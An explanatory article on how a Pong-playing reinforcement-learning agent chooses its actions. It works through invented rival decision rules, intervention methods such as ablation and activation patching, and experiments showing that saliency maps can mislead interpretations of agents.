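# How a reinforcement-learning agent computes its action: explanations by features and circuits, and how to verify them

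## What happens inside an agent when it chooses an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. The agent acts, its situation changes, and it sometimes receives a reward or penalty, but it is not told which action was right. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that choices that tended to lead to reward become more likely. In most current agents, training adjusts a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose constants (the weights) start out random. The network computes the agent's policy, a function that takes what the agent observes and returns a probability for each available action.

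People design the training procedure but do not specify what the network learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks. An agent can therefore play a game very well without anyone, including its developers, knowing how it chooses its moves. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the network's internal computations as well as its behaviour.

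Old video games are convenient for studying this. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, introduced software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The program receives the screen image, sends back a joystick input, and gets the change in score as its reward. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network design on seven of these games, including Pong, using only pixels and score.

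### The game

Pong is a simplified version of table tennis. Two paddles slide up and down on opposite sides of a court, and a ball bounces off them and the walls. The agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left, according to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* documentation page. The agent earns +1 when the ball gets past the opponent and −1 when it gets past the agent's own paddle, and the game ends when one side has 21 points (*Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, 2022), so the final margin ranges from −21 to +21. Good agents come close to the maximum. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) reports an average of 20.59 for the reference version of PPO, a widely used training algorithm.

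The game accepts six button inputs, but they produce only three distinct actions. Pressing fire has the same effect as pressing nothing, and holding fire while pressing left or right changes nothing (*Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, 2019). RIGHT moves the paddle up and LEFT moves it down (*A quantum-classical reinforcement learning model to play Atari games*, 2024). This odd mapping arises because people played the original with a continuous dial, which the Atari research software converts to discrete left and right presses (*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, 2025). From here on, the actions are called up, down and stay.

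In the current default version, the emulator also repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 instead of executing the one the agent just chose. Researchers call these sticky actions.

Very little is going on in this game. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, puts the full situation at roughly five numbers, for the positions and velocities of the ball and the two paddles. What makes it a learning problem is that these numbers are nowhere in the input, which is a picture, and that the reward comes late. The move that decides a point may precede the point by a second or more. Training algorithms deal with the delay by aiming at the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

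R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a common setting, and the agent makes 15 decisions a second, a point received one second from now counts about 0.86 times as much as a point received now.

### One decision, from pixels to paddle

The console draws 60 screens a second. The agent chooses an action on every fourth one, and the emulator repeats that action until the next choice. A preprocessing step converts the screen to greyscale, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks it with the three processed screens before it. The network receives this stack, which covers about a fifth of a second.

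The agent receives a stack of recent frames because a single frame cannot show motion. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, give the example of Pong, where one frame shows the positions of the ball and the paddles but not the ball's velocity, which a player needs in order to place the paddle well. They also built a network with a memory that carries information from one step to the next, and it could play from single frames, even when the screen was blank half the time. Stacking frames is a simpler way to give the agent information about velocity.

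The standard network then processes the stack in five steps. ICLR Blog Track's guide lists the layers, and the sizes follow from them:

| Layer | Make-up | Numbers it outputs | Area of the screen one unit draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 4 frames of 84×84 | 28,224 | – |
| Convolution 1 | 32 filters, 8×8, step 4 | 12,800 | 8×8 pixels |
| Convolution 2 | 64 filters, 4×4, step 2 | 5,184 | 20×20 pixels |
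| Convolution 3 | 64 filters, 3×3, step 1 | 3,136 | 36×36 pixels |
| Fully connected | 512 units | 512 | whole screen |
| Output heads | 6 action scores, 1 value | 7 | whole screen |

A convolutional layer consists of filters, each a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At every position, the filter multiplies the patch beneath it by its weights, adds up the results, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. This produces a map, called a channel, of where the pattern the filter detects occurs on the screen. Because the first filters span all four frames, they can detect movement as well as shapes.

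Hausknecht and Stone looked for the inputs that most strongly activate individual filters in a network that took ten frames as input and played Pong with a flickering screen. Most first-layer filters responded only to the paddle. Second-layer filters responded to a ball moving in a particular direction, and some to the ball and paddle together. Nearly all third-layer filters responded to interactions between the ball and paddle, including deflections.

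A unit in the third convolutional layer receives input from a patch 36 pixels wide on an 84-pixel-wide screen (last column of the table). When the ball is on the far side of the court, no such patch can include both the ball and the agent's paddle. The network can first combine information about the two in the fully connected layer, where each of the 512 units takes a weighted sum of all the third layer's outputs. The fully connected layer also holds about 95 per cent of the network's 1.7 million weights. This is still the usual design, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Pong experiments that use it.

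The network computes one raw score per action, called a logit, from the 512 units. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

P(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

For example, hypothetical logits of 2 for up, 0 for stay and −1 for down give probabilities of about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. Adding the same amount to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between the logits matter. The agent then draws an action at random with these probabilities, so it may act differently in two identical situations. If there are six buttons and two of them move the agent up, the probability of moving up is the sum of the probabilities of those two buttons. An explanation of the agent should predict this sum, because how the network splits it between the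 two buttons makes no difference to play.

### The other output

The same 512 units feed a second output, the value head, which produces a single number estimating the return the agent can expect from its current state. Training uses this estimate to judge whether things went better or worse than expected after an action. The value head does not choose actions during play, so deleting it from a finished agent would not change its moves. Several designs share this arrangement, including the agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), which had a memory layer and ended in one unit per action plus one for value. But the 2013 network of Mnih and colleagues had no policy output. It estimated the future reward of each action, and the agent mostly took the action with the highest estimate.

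When the policy and the value estimate share a layer, its units are harder to interpret, because some of the information they hold may be there for the value estimate. In Norton's study, for example, the agents kept random, untrained convolutional layers, with two trainable layers of 64 units on top. One agent that reached expert play used only three units in the first trainable layer. Two of them differed clearly in activity depending on whether the agent went up, went down or stayed. The third, unit 54, barely did. It scored 0.014 on a measure of how well a unit separates the actions, against 0.72 and 0.80 for the others, but setting it to zero cut the agent's result from +19.4 to +7.4.

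Norton's reading is that unit 54 mainly encodes value, with which it does correlate. That cannot be the whole story. The value head takes no part in choosing moves, so the twelve lost points must have come through the action logits. A unit can evidently matter to the policy in combination with others while telling the actions apart poorly on its own. (One of the two "action" units, incidentally, correlates with value just as strongly as unit 54 does.)

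### Features and circuits

To explain the network in a way people can follow, researchers need a description simpler than a list of its 1.7 million weights but more detailed than "it follows the ball". The usual vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of a network that classifies photographs. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or, in Pong, the height of the ball. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them.

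The car detector described by Olah and colleagues shows how features and circuits fit together. One layer contains units that respond to car windows and units that respond to wheels. A unit in the next layer has weights that raise its activation for windows in the upper part of its patch and for wheels in the lower part. This unit responds to cars, and its weights show why. In Pong, a similar unit might receive positive weights from "ball" in the upper half of a patch and from "paddle" in the lower half, and in turn raise the logit for up. Whether a given agent contains such a unit has to be investigated. Olah and colleagues stress that claims of this kind can be tested, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

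A feature may not correspond to any single unit. Suppose one unit's activation equals the ball's height plus the paddle's height, and another's equals the ball's height plus twice the paddle's. Neither activation equals the ball's height, but twice the first minus the second does. Olah and colleagues therefore define features as directions, meaning weighted combinations of the units in a layer, the simplest being a single unit.

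A single unit may also respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such a unit polysemantic. One unit in the photograph network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues traced one way this mixing arises. The network builds a clean car detector in one layer, then spreads the car feature across units in the next layer that mostly detect dogs. They explain this by what they call superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. This can work if the features seldom occur together, because later layers can still tell them apart.

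Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic units arose even though there were enough units for every feature. That caveat has some force for Pong, because a layer of 512 units has plenty of room for the five quantities a physicist would list, although the network may well represent many more. Their definition of a feature is also stricter than the one from 2020. The activation must be causally relevant to the concept as well as predictive of it, so a pattern that only correlates with the ball's height would not qualify.

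### Sensing, analysing, acting

In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, Neel Nanda suggests thinking of a network as having three parts. "Sensory neurons" turn raw data into features, for example turning the pixels of a Pong game into the position and velocity of the ball. A middle part analyses those features and works out what to do, and "motor neurons" convert the conclusion into an action. Nanda, who works mainly on language models, offers this as a rough guide and warns that the parts need not sit in separate layers. Some of the sensing may happen in layer 1 and the rest in layer 2, while other units in layer 2 already process layer 1's results.

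In the Pong agent, the convolutional layers do more than find the ball. Some third-layer filters respond to a ball meeting a paddle, so they already relate one object to another. The processing beyond perception is therefore not confined to the fully connected layer, even though the network's design seems to divide the work that way.

### Two ways to intervene

Observing a network's activations reveals correlations. To find causal dependencies, researchers change something inside the network and watch the output.

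Ablation removes a part of the network, by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, and lets the rest run as before. If the behaviour changes, the network was relying on that part in the situations tested. Norton ablated unit 54 by setting it to zero. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports both kinds of ablation on a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Deleting a chosen set of neurons and fixing them at their averages each caused a sharp drop in performance. Replacing those neurons with simple decision trees that imitated them kept accuracy high. This result is more informative because it tests a description of what the neurons compute.

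Activation replacement, or activation patching, runs the network on one input but overwrites a chosen activation with its value on another input. If the output moves towards what the second input would have produced, that activation carries some of the difference between the two inputs. Nanda recommends starting with two inputs that are nearly alike but lead to different actions, so that everything irrelevant cancels out. In Pong, these could be two stacks of frames that differ only in the height of the ball.

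### Three questions about the same agent

We can ask what an agent does, what information it uses, and how it computes its action from that information. Recordings of play can answer the first question. The second concerns the input and what the layers retain of it, and the third concerns the steps between that information and the action. Barez and colleagues draw much the same distinction when they sort research methods by the evidence each can give. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) ties understanding to the third question, describing it as knowing the mechanism well enough to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

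Suppose an agent's paddle reliably meets the ball, and experiments show that its 512 units represent the ball's height and that disturbing this quantity ruins its play. These findings fit an agent that predicts where the ball will arrive and moves there, but they fit equally well with one that just keeps its paddle level with the ball. Against a slow ball, the two would look much alike. Which calculation the network performs, if either, depends on what its layers do with the ball's height between the pixels and the logits.

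## A paddle-and-ball explanation written out in full

We invented the Pong agent used here because these calculations are easiest to compare when we know every number in advance. Its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy. Only its court follows a real one, from *GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), a set of games for testing language models. *GAMEBoT* places the agent's paddle at horizontal position 140, the opponent's at 20, and the walls at heights 16 and 176.

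Height increases downwards from the top of the screen, as is usual for Atari images, so a ball with a negative vertical velocity is rising. Lin and colleagues measure height upwards, but their layout still fits because flipping the court about its middle leaves the walls at the same two height values.

### The intercept account

The centre of the agent's paddle is at height 50. The ball is at (100, 60) with velocity (+4, −2), so it moves 4 to the right and 2 up at each step. One step is one decision by the agent.

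Suppose the agent works out where the ball will cross its own side of the court and moves its paddle there. Let x and y be the ball's position, v_x and v_y its velocity, and p the height of the agent's paddle. The whole rule is then:

steps until arrival: n = (140 − x) / v_x

arrival height: h = y + n · v_y

error: e = h − p

logits: up = −0.1 · e, down = +0.1 · e, stay = 0.5

In the example, the ball has 40 units to cover at 4 per step, so n = 10. In that time it rises 20 units, so h = 40. The error is 40 − 50 = −10, which means the ball will arrive above the paddle. The logits are 1 for up, −1 for down and 0.5 for stay. The softmax function turns them into probabilities of about 0.57, 0.08 and 0.35, so the agent will most likely go up.

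The constant 0.5 for staying gives the rule some tolerance. Up is the most likely action only when the error is below −5, and down only when it is above +5. Between those values, staying is the most likely action. This is sensible because the paddles in Lin and colleagues' example are 16 units tall and would still meet the ball.

These equations form a causal model, not just a summary of the agent's moves. Each line describes what depends on what, and it should still hold if someone sets one of the quantities by hand. If h were forced to 70 while the picture stayed the same, the error would become +20 and the probability of going down would rise to about 0.81. The model also predicts that moving the ball to (120, 50) with the same velocity would leave the action probabilities exactly the same, because the ball would need 5 steps and still arrive at height 40. Both predictions are useful because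 they could easily turn out to be wrong.

### Three other rules

An agent following the ball makes no prediction. It compares the ball's present height with its own:

e = y − p

The logits depend on e as before. *Human-like generalization in a machine through predicate learning* (2018) trains a network on Pong with the basic form of this rule as the right answer: go up if the ball is higher than the paddle, down if it is lower, and stay if they are level. With the ball at height 60, the error is +10, so the invented agent will most likely go down, away from where the ball will arrive.

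A paddle that always stays level with the ball will be in the right place at the end, because as the ball approaches, its height gets closer to its arrival height. This rule fails when the ball climbs or falls faster than the paddle can move. In a worked example from Lin and colleagues, the ball climbs 8 units per frame while the agent's paddle moves 3 or 4. An agent that aims at the arrival height has an advantage against a ball like that.

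An agent following the opponent uses the height q of the other paddle, and the ball appears nowhere in its rule:

e = q − p

This can work because the computer opponent follows the ball with a small delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every tenth frame. The correlation between the two was 99.6 per cent, so the height of the opponent's paddle gives a close estimate of the ball's height.

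The memorised-sequence account needs no heights at all:

action at step t = m_t

Here m is a fixed list of moves, such as up, up, stay, down, and t counts the steps since the game began. The list wins only if the game unfolds in the same way every time. The Farama Foundation documents one version of Pong that comes close to this, with no repeated actions and no random frame-skipping. Sticky actions make the list unreliable because the game sometimes repeats the previous move instead of making the next one. With a repeat probability of 0.25, ten moves that each differ from the one before are all carried out as listed only about 6 per cent of the time (0.75 to the tenth power). Norton used sticky actions to make sure that the agents were reacting to the game.

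The standard Pong network has no memory or step counter, so it could replay a list of moves only by recognising each stack of frames and producing the move that goes with it. The account then amounts to a table matching familiar pictures to moves, and it gives no prediction for an unfamiliar picture. In *200 COP in MI*, Nanda advises beginners to avoid tasks where the network would just memorise a fixed series of steps, since there would be little to learn from it.

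### Where the rules agree and where they part

The table gives the most likely action under each of the other three rules. In every row, the agent's paddle is at 50 and the ball is at (100, 60).

| Ball's velocity | Opponent's height | Intercept | Ball-following | Opponent-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+4, 0) | 60 | error +10, down | error +10, down | error +10, down |
| (+4, −2) | 62 | error −10, up | error +10, down | error +12, down |
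| (+4, 0) | 40 | error +10, down | error +10, down | error −10, up |

When the ball flies horizontally and the opponent is at the same height as the ball, the three rules give the same action and the same probabilities. Recordings of such moments therefore can't show which rule the agent uses, however many there are.

In ordinary play, a rising ball separates the intercept rule from the other two. The opponent's height of 62 is realistic because a ball rising by 2 per step was at 62 one step earlier, and the opponent lags slightly. Ball-following and opponent-following still both favor going down, and differ only in its probability, which is 0.57 for ball-following and 0.63 for opponent-following. An explanation that gives only the most likely action could not distinguish them here.

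To separate those two clearly, the opponent has to be somewhere the ball is not. The correlation is 99.6 per cent, so that hardly ever happens, and researchers have to change the game. Delfosse and colleagues changed the real game by making the opponent invisible in one version and stopping it after it returned the ball in another.

A trained network may also mix these rules. Suppose its target height is 0.5 times the arrival height, plus 0.3 times the ball's present height, plus 0.2 times the opponent's height. For the rising ball, this gives 0.5 · 40 + 0.3 · 60 + 0.2 · 62 = 50.4. The paddle is already at 50, so the agent would most likely stay, which none of the three rules favours in that state.

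### Why "it watches the ball" is not an account

People often explain a Pong agent by saying that it watches the ball. This is true of both the intercept agent and the ball-following agent, yet they move in opposite directions when the ball is rising. The explanation leaves out which property of the ball matters and how the agent uses it, so you can't use it to predict the agent's action in any state. It could even be true of an agent whose moves depend only on the opponent, if the network tracked the ball to estimate value.

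An explanation this loose is also very hard to refute, because whatever the Pong agent did next, someone could still say that it was watching the ball. This case shows why *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes falsifiability part of the definition of a mechanistic explanation.

Experiments can leave the same gap, because disturbing the network's information about the ball would ruin the play of both an agent that intercepts the ball and one that follows it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance from causal role, and they would call the lost points evidence of relevance. To establish the role, they recommend predicting which later quantities should change, how they should change, and which should stay the same. If the intercept account is right, raising h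 by 10 inside the network should raise the logit for down by 1, lower the logit for up by 1, and leave the network's representation of the ball's present height unchanged.

An exact rule also implies that the quantities it omits don't affect the choice. *LICORICE* (2024) describes Pong with seven quantities, including the velocity and acceleration of the agent's paddle and its jerk, the rate at which the acceleration changes. None of these three is in the intercept equations. The equations therefore imply that a paddle at height 50 leads to the same choice whether it is moving or at rest, and an experiment could show otherwise.

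### From the rule to the weights

The intercept equations would describe only what the network computes overall, even if they gave the right probabilities in every state. They leave out the mechanism, which philosophers of science define as a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) applies this definition to neural networks. In a neural network, the entities are units, channels or directions in the activations, and the activities are what the weights do with them.

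One way to build the rule into a network uses channels that respond to a ball moving in a particular direction. Hausknecht and Stone found filters of this kind in a real Pong network. Suppose one channel responds only to balls that rise 1 unit for every 2 they travel to the right. Its activation is 1 at the ball's location and 0 everywhere else. A single unit in the fully connected layer, which we can call the arrival unit, receives input from every location in this channel, and the weight from location (x, y) is

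y + x/2 − 70

This is the height at which a ball at that location, flying in that direction, will reach the agent's side. Only the ball's location is active, so the arrival unit receives 60 + 50 − 70 = 40, the correct arrival height. The unit has a similar set of weights for every other direction the ball can fly, but those channels are currently inactive.

A second unit, built the same way, outputs the paddle's height, 50. The logit for up weights the arrival unit by −0.1 and the paddle unit by +0.1, which gives −4 + 5 = 1. The logit for down uses the opposite weights and comes to −1, and the logit for stay is a constant 0.5. These logits are the same as before, so the probabilities are too.

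This network never computes n, the number of steps until the ball arrives. The equations include n because people find it natural to work out the time first and the height second. The network goes from position and direction to arrival height in one step, with the answers stored in its weights. The intercept equations would therefore predict every action correctly but would still be wrong about how this network reaches them. A probe might well find a quantity in the layers that correlates with n, even though the network has no need to compute n.

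The invented circuit is also tidier than a trained one could be. The standard network's last convolutional layer outputs 64 maps of 7 by 7 positions, and neighbouring positions are about 20 lines apart on the original screen, which is more than the height of a paddle. To locate the ball precisely, a trained network would have to combine the strengths of several neighbouring activations. An explanation would have to describe how the network does this or report some error.

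Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a real example of two different computations with similar results in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*. They trained a neural network to play and, at the same time, trained a set of equations to give the same action probabilities. The equations use only the coordinates of the objects on the screen, whereas the network works from hidden activations. The equations play Pong very well, with an average score of 20.9 out of a possible 21. They fully describe their own computation, but they describe the network's behavior only to the extent that the two match, and they don't show how the network computes its actions.

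Exact rules taken from trained agents are also much longer than the invented one. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) print two Pong policies in full: the equations of Luo and colleagues and a decision tree from Delfosse and colleagues. The tree has about thirty endpoints. Some of its questions lead to the same action whatever the answer, and one compares the ball's horizontal position with the opponent's height, which has no obvious meaning in the game. The equations contain squares and products of paddle heights from four successive frames. Emunds and colleagues consider both policies fully transparent but hard for people to interpret because of their size. A correct account of a real agent may be more like these than like the short intercept rule.

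### What a complete account must state

For the invented agent or a real one, a complete account would have to include the following:

1. The rule itself, exact enough to give a probability for every action. "It aims for the ball" is too vague, while the intercept equations with their constants are exact enough.
2. The place of each quantity in the network, and its scale. In the invented circuit, the arrival height is the activation of one unit, and an activation of 40 means height 40. Hu and colleagues advise treating the choice of a unit, a direction or a larger pattern as a hypothesis to test, because researchers tend to assume that the computation is organised at whatever level their method happens to examine.
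3. The weights that compute each quantity, from the pixels to the logits. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations* asks for a continuous chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps. The circuit above fails this standard, because it simply assumes the channels that detect the ball's direction.
4. Which quantities the policy uses, as opposed to those the network merely contains. The opponent's height might be easy to read from the 512 units of the fully connected layer and still have no effect on the action.
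5. The range of states in which the account holds. This should include whether it applies only to one trained network or also to others trained in the same way. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithm stayed much the same across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed.
6. What remains unexplained, such as states where the predicted probabilities are wrong and parts of the network that affect the logits but have no role in the account.

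The intercept equations work only when the ball is flying towards the agent. If the ball in the example flies away with velocity (−4, −2), they give n = −10 and an arrival height of 80, which are meaningless because the ball will not arrive. A network still has to choose an action in such states, which make up a large part of every rally. Lin and colleagues' written strategy for Pong has a separate instruction for this case, to move the paddle to the middle of the court. An intercept account of a real agent would need a similar instruction, or it would have to be limited to balls flying towards the agent. It would also have to cover the moments when the ball is not visible, since Delfosse and colleagues note that it flickers on the Atari screen.

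### Balls that bounce

The equations also assume that the ball flies in a straight line until it arrives. Lin and colleagues work through a case in which it bounces first. Their height coordinate increases upwards. The ball is at (79, 152), moving 4 to the right and 8 up per frame. A straight line would reach the agent's side at height 274, well above the court's upper wall at 176. The ball will instead hit that wall at x = 91, bounce down and arrive at height 78. The agent's paddle covers heights 59 to 75, so it should move up slightly.

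The rule also needs a correction for bounces. If the straight-line arrival height u is beyond the wall at 176, the actual arrival height is h = 352 − u, which here gives 352 − 274 = 78. If u is beyond the wall at 16, h = 32 − u. A steep ball may need both corrections, one after the other.

In this state, a single action shows very little about which rule the agent follows. An agent that allows for the bounce goes up, because 78 is just above its paddle. An agent that ignores the bounce also goes up, because 274 is far above it, and so does an agent that follows the ball at 152. Their actions differ only a few frames later, when the first agent should stop and the other two keep going up. Lin and colleagues graded language models on the predicted arrival height as well as the result of the game, because a player can choose the right action after faulty reasoning. GPT-4o mini gave the ball's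 direction correctly 98 per cent of the time but its arrival height only 61 per cent.

Inside a network, the bounce could be handled in quite different ways. The invented circuit needs no extra parts. The weight for that location and direction is simply 78, and the number 274 never occurs. Another network might first compute 274 and then correct it with a unit that becomes active only when the straight line ends beyond the wall:

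h = u − 2 · max(0, u − 176) = 274 − 2 · 98 = 78

Both networks would make the same moves, but only one contains a straight-line arrival height. Researchers could look for that quantity and change it, provided their account predicts where it should be.

A network with memory could also follow the ball step by step. *A Neural Programming Language for the Reservoir Computer* (2022) describes a variant of Pong programmed directly into such a network. Besides the positions and the ball's velocity, the program has four contact variables, one for each of three walls and one for the paddle. The ball moves at constant velocity until contact and then reverses. This network simulates the game and does not choose moves, but an agent could in principle use a similar simulation to predict where the ball ends up. The number 274 would not occur in this simulation either, because the simulated ball never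 leaves the court.

Research on humans and monkeys also uses bouncing balls. *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables* describes a task in which a ball crosses a frame with reflecting walls, and a large rectangle hides the last part of its path. The ball is visible for about 1.2 seconds on average and hidden for about 0.9. A player can't steer by the ball's height while it is hidden, so success requires some estimate of where the ball is or will be. Ordinary Pong has no such rectangle, so an agent can put off estimating the ball's path until the bounce is over and the remaining path is straight.

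An agent that waits in this way would satisfy the simple intercept equations only after the last bounce. A correct explanation of it would need two rules and a condition for switching between them, and researchers who tested it only on straight shots would find just one of the rules.

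## Why a sensible-looking explanation can be wrong

The intercept account and its rivals are easy to tell apart on paper because each specifies its constants. Most explanations of trained agents have started out less precise. A researcher watches the agent play, overlays the screen with a heatmap of the regions that affect its choice (a saliency map), and then describes what the agent seems to be doing. Several well-known claims about how Pong agents play rest on these maps, and later experiments cast doubt on some of those claims.

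### What a saliency map measures

Every saliency map shows how much the network's output changes when something in the picture changes. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes the usual methods. The gradient method calculates how fast each logit would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter, and plots the size of that rate for every pixel. Object masking finds whole objects by matching them against stored templates, paints over one in the background colour, and measures how much the network's estimates of future reward change.

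Sam Greydanus and colleagues, in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps hard to read and objected that a gradient can pick out changes with no physical meaning, such as faint speckle that no frame of the game would contain. They blurred the picture instead, one small spot at a time:

I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M

Here I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and M is a mask with its peak at the chosen spot, fading out over several pixels. The result I′ is the original frame with one smudge on it. The network runs on both versions, and the score for that spot is

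S = ½ Σ_b (z_b − z′_b)²

where z_b is the logit for action b on the original frame and z′_b is the logit on the smudged one. The frames are 80 by 80 pixels and the smudge moves in steps of 5, so one map takes 256 smudged copies. The same procedure applied to the value head gives a separate map of the regions that affect the estimate of future reward.

The score S squares the change in each logit, which removes the direction of the change. Suppose a smudge on the ball makes two of the invented agents from the previous section, the one that intercepts the ball and the one that follows it, misjudge the ball's height by 5 but not its velocity. This shifts the first agent's estimate of the arrival height and the second agent's estimate of the present height by 5, so the error e shifts by 5 in both. The logits for up and down each change by 0.5, the logit for stay doesn't change, and S = ½ · (0.25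 + 0.25) = 0.25. Both agents get the same score at the ball, yet they can move in opposite directions when it is rising.

A spot can also be bright when smudging it doesn't change the policy. If a smudge raised all six logits by 1, the action probabilities would stay the same, but S would be 3. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because the maps were sharper than with probabilities.

### The kill shot

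Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that beat the computer opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a "kill shot", a return that the opponent could not reach. From watching it play, they thought the agent lured the opponent towards the bottom of the court and then aimed for the top. They changed their minds after seeing the saliency maps. While the ball was approaching, the agent's own paddle was bright and almost everything else was dark, even the ball. After the agent had hit the shot, the brightness centred on the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the predictability of Pong. It had learned that a precise series of actions wins a point with high certainty, and it had overfitted to this one opponent. That is close to the memorised-sequence account. *Visual Rationalizations*, by Weitkamp and colleagues, likewise describes a Pong agent that repeated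 one winning shot.

The ball may be dark on the map for another reason. This agent had a memory layer, and the smudge fell only on the current frame. If the agent had worked out the ball's path several frames earlier and kept the result in memory, it would hardly react to a smudge on the ball now, and its map would look the same as that of an agent replaying a fixed series of moves. Greydanus and colleagues also shrank the memory layer's contents by 1 per cent and found that this changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. That fits an agent relying on a remembered path, although they warn that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

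The researchers did test their saliency maps in a case where they knew the answer. They trained agents to copy a strong player's choices and added a few pixels at the top of each frame that showed the strong player's most likely action. Control agents got random pixels in the same place. All the agents reached human level or better, and watching them play did not reveal which ones were using the hints. The saliency maps revealed which ones were in all three games tested.

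The maps also helped non-experts. In one test, 31 students watched two Breakout agents and judged which was more robust. At first, 48 per cent chose the hint-reading agent and 36 per cent chose the control. After seeing the maps, 26 per cent chose the hint-reading agent and 58 per cent chose the control.

A map can show that an agent depends on something it should not be using if that thing occupies its own area of the screen and looks out of place. In Pong, the ball and both paddles all look like reasonable things to depend on, so a map that highlights them leaves open what the network does with them.

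### Forty-six claims, three experiments

Atrey and colleagues surveyed 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods. In 11 of them they found 46 claims about an agent's behaviour that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 described the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three of the claims were followed up with an experiment. In one experiment, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet right beside it. The agent went past without eating the pellet. None of the four Pong claims in the survey, all from the kill-shot study, was followed up with an experiment.

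Some claims could not have been tested as their authors worded them. One said that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest shot at a diver because it had misunderstood the diver as an enemy. Nobody had said what the agent would do differently if it had understood, so no observation could count against the claim. Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form of words:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

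In Pong, the intercept account might be that the ball is salient, so the agent has learned to represent the height at which the ball will arrive, and as a result its paddle reaches that height before the ball does. The saliency map is evidence for only the first of these three claims. The other two can be false even if the first is true, and a researcher can test each of them separately.

Atrey and colleagues ran such tests by changing the state of the game rather than just the pixels, because blurring part of the screen creates an image the game would never draw, and nobody knows what a network should output for such an image. The researchers used Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets users set the position of every object, and trained agents on two of those games.

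The first game was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall at the top of the screen. Good players break a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces above it and destroys many bricks. The maps were bright around a half-finished tunnel, and a common explanation is that agents learn to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues found that the brightness instead depended on where on the screen the tunnel was. If the common explanation were right, the bright region should move with the tunnel. When they shifted the whole pattern of bricks sideways, the tunnel became dimmer after a move to the left and brighter after a move to the right. They then moved the ball and paddle to the left as well, to restore the relative positions, and also tried mirror images of the scene, but neither brought back the original pattern.

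This undermines the general claim that the agent aims at tunnels. It is weaker evidence about what the agent does, because the experiment compared maps with other maps. The last part of the template is about behaviour, and a direct test of it would have counted where the agent sends the ball after the tunnel has moved. The agent may well aim at a tunnel on one side and have learned nothing about the other. A network with a fully connected layer has separate weights for each part of the screen, and nothing in its design makes it treat left and right alike.

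In the second game, Amidar, the player walks along a grid of passages and avoids enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency maps as the player's figure. Amidar is deterministic, so one hypothesis was that the agent had memorised a route and used the score to tell which move came next. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero periodically, replacing it with random values, fixing it for the whole game, and starting it at 3,000 and counting down. They compared rewards and saliency maps over the first 1,000 steps, averaged over 50 runs.

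All four changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the score's brightness on the maps barely changed. For the object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27. The maps correctly marked the displayed score as important, but they looked much the same whether the agent was doing well or badly, so they could not show what the agent used the score for.

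The score is on the Pong screen too, so the standard network could use it as a rough step counter. *JAXtari* (2026), a fast reimplementation of Atari games, includes a version of Pong in which the score always reads zero. An agent should play worse in this version if it replays moves by rally number, but not if it reacts to the ball.

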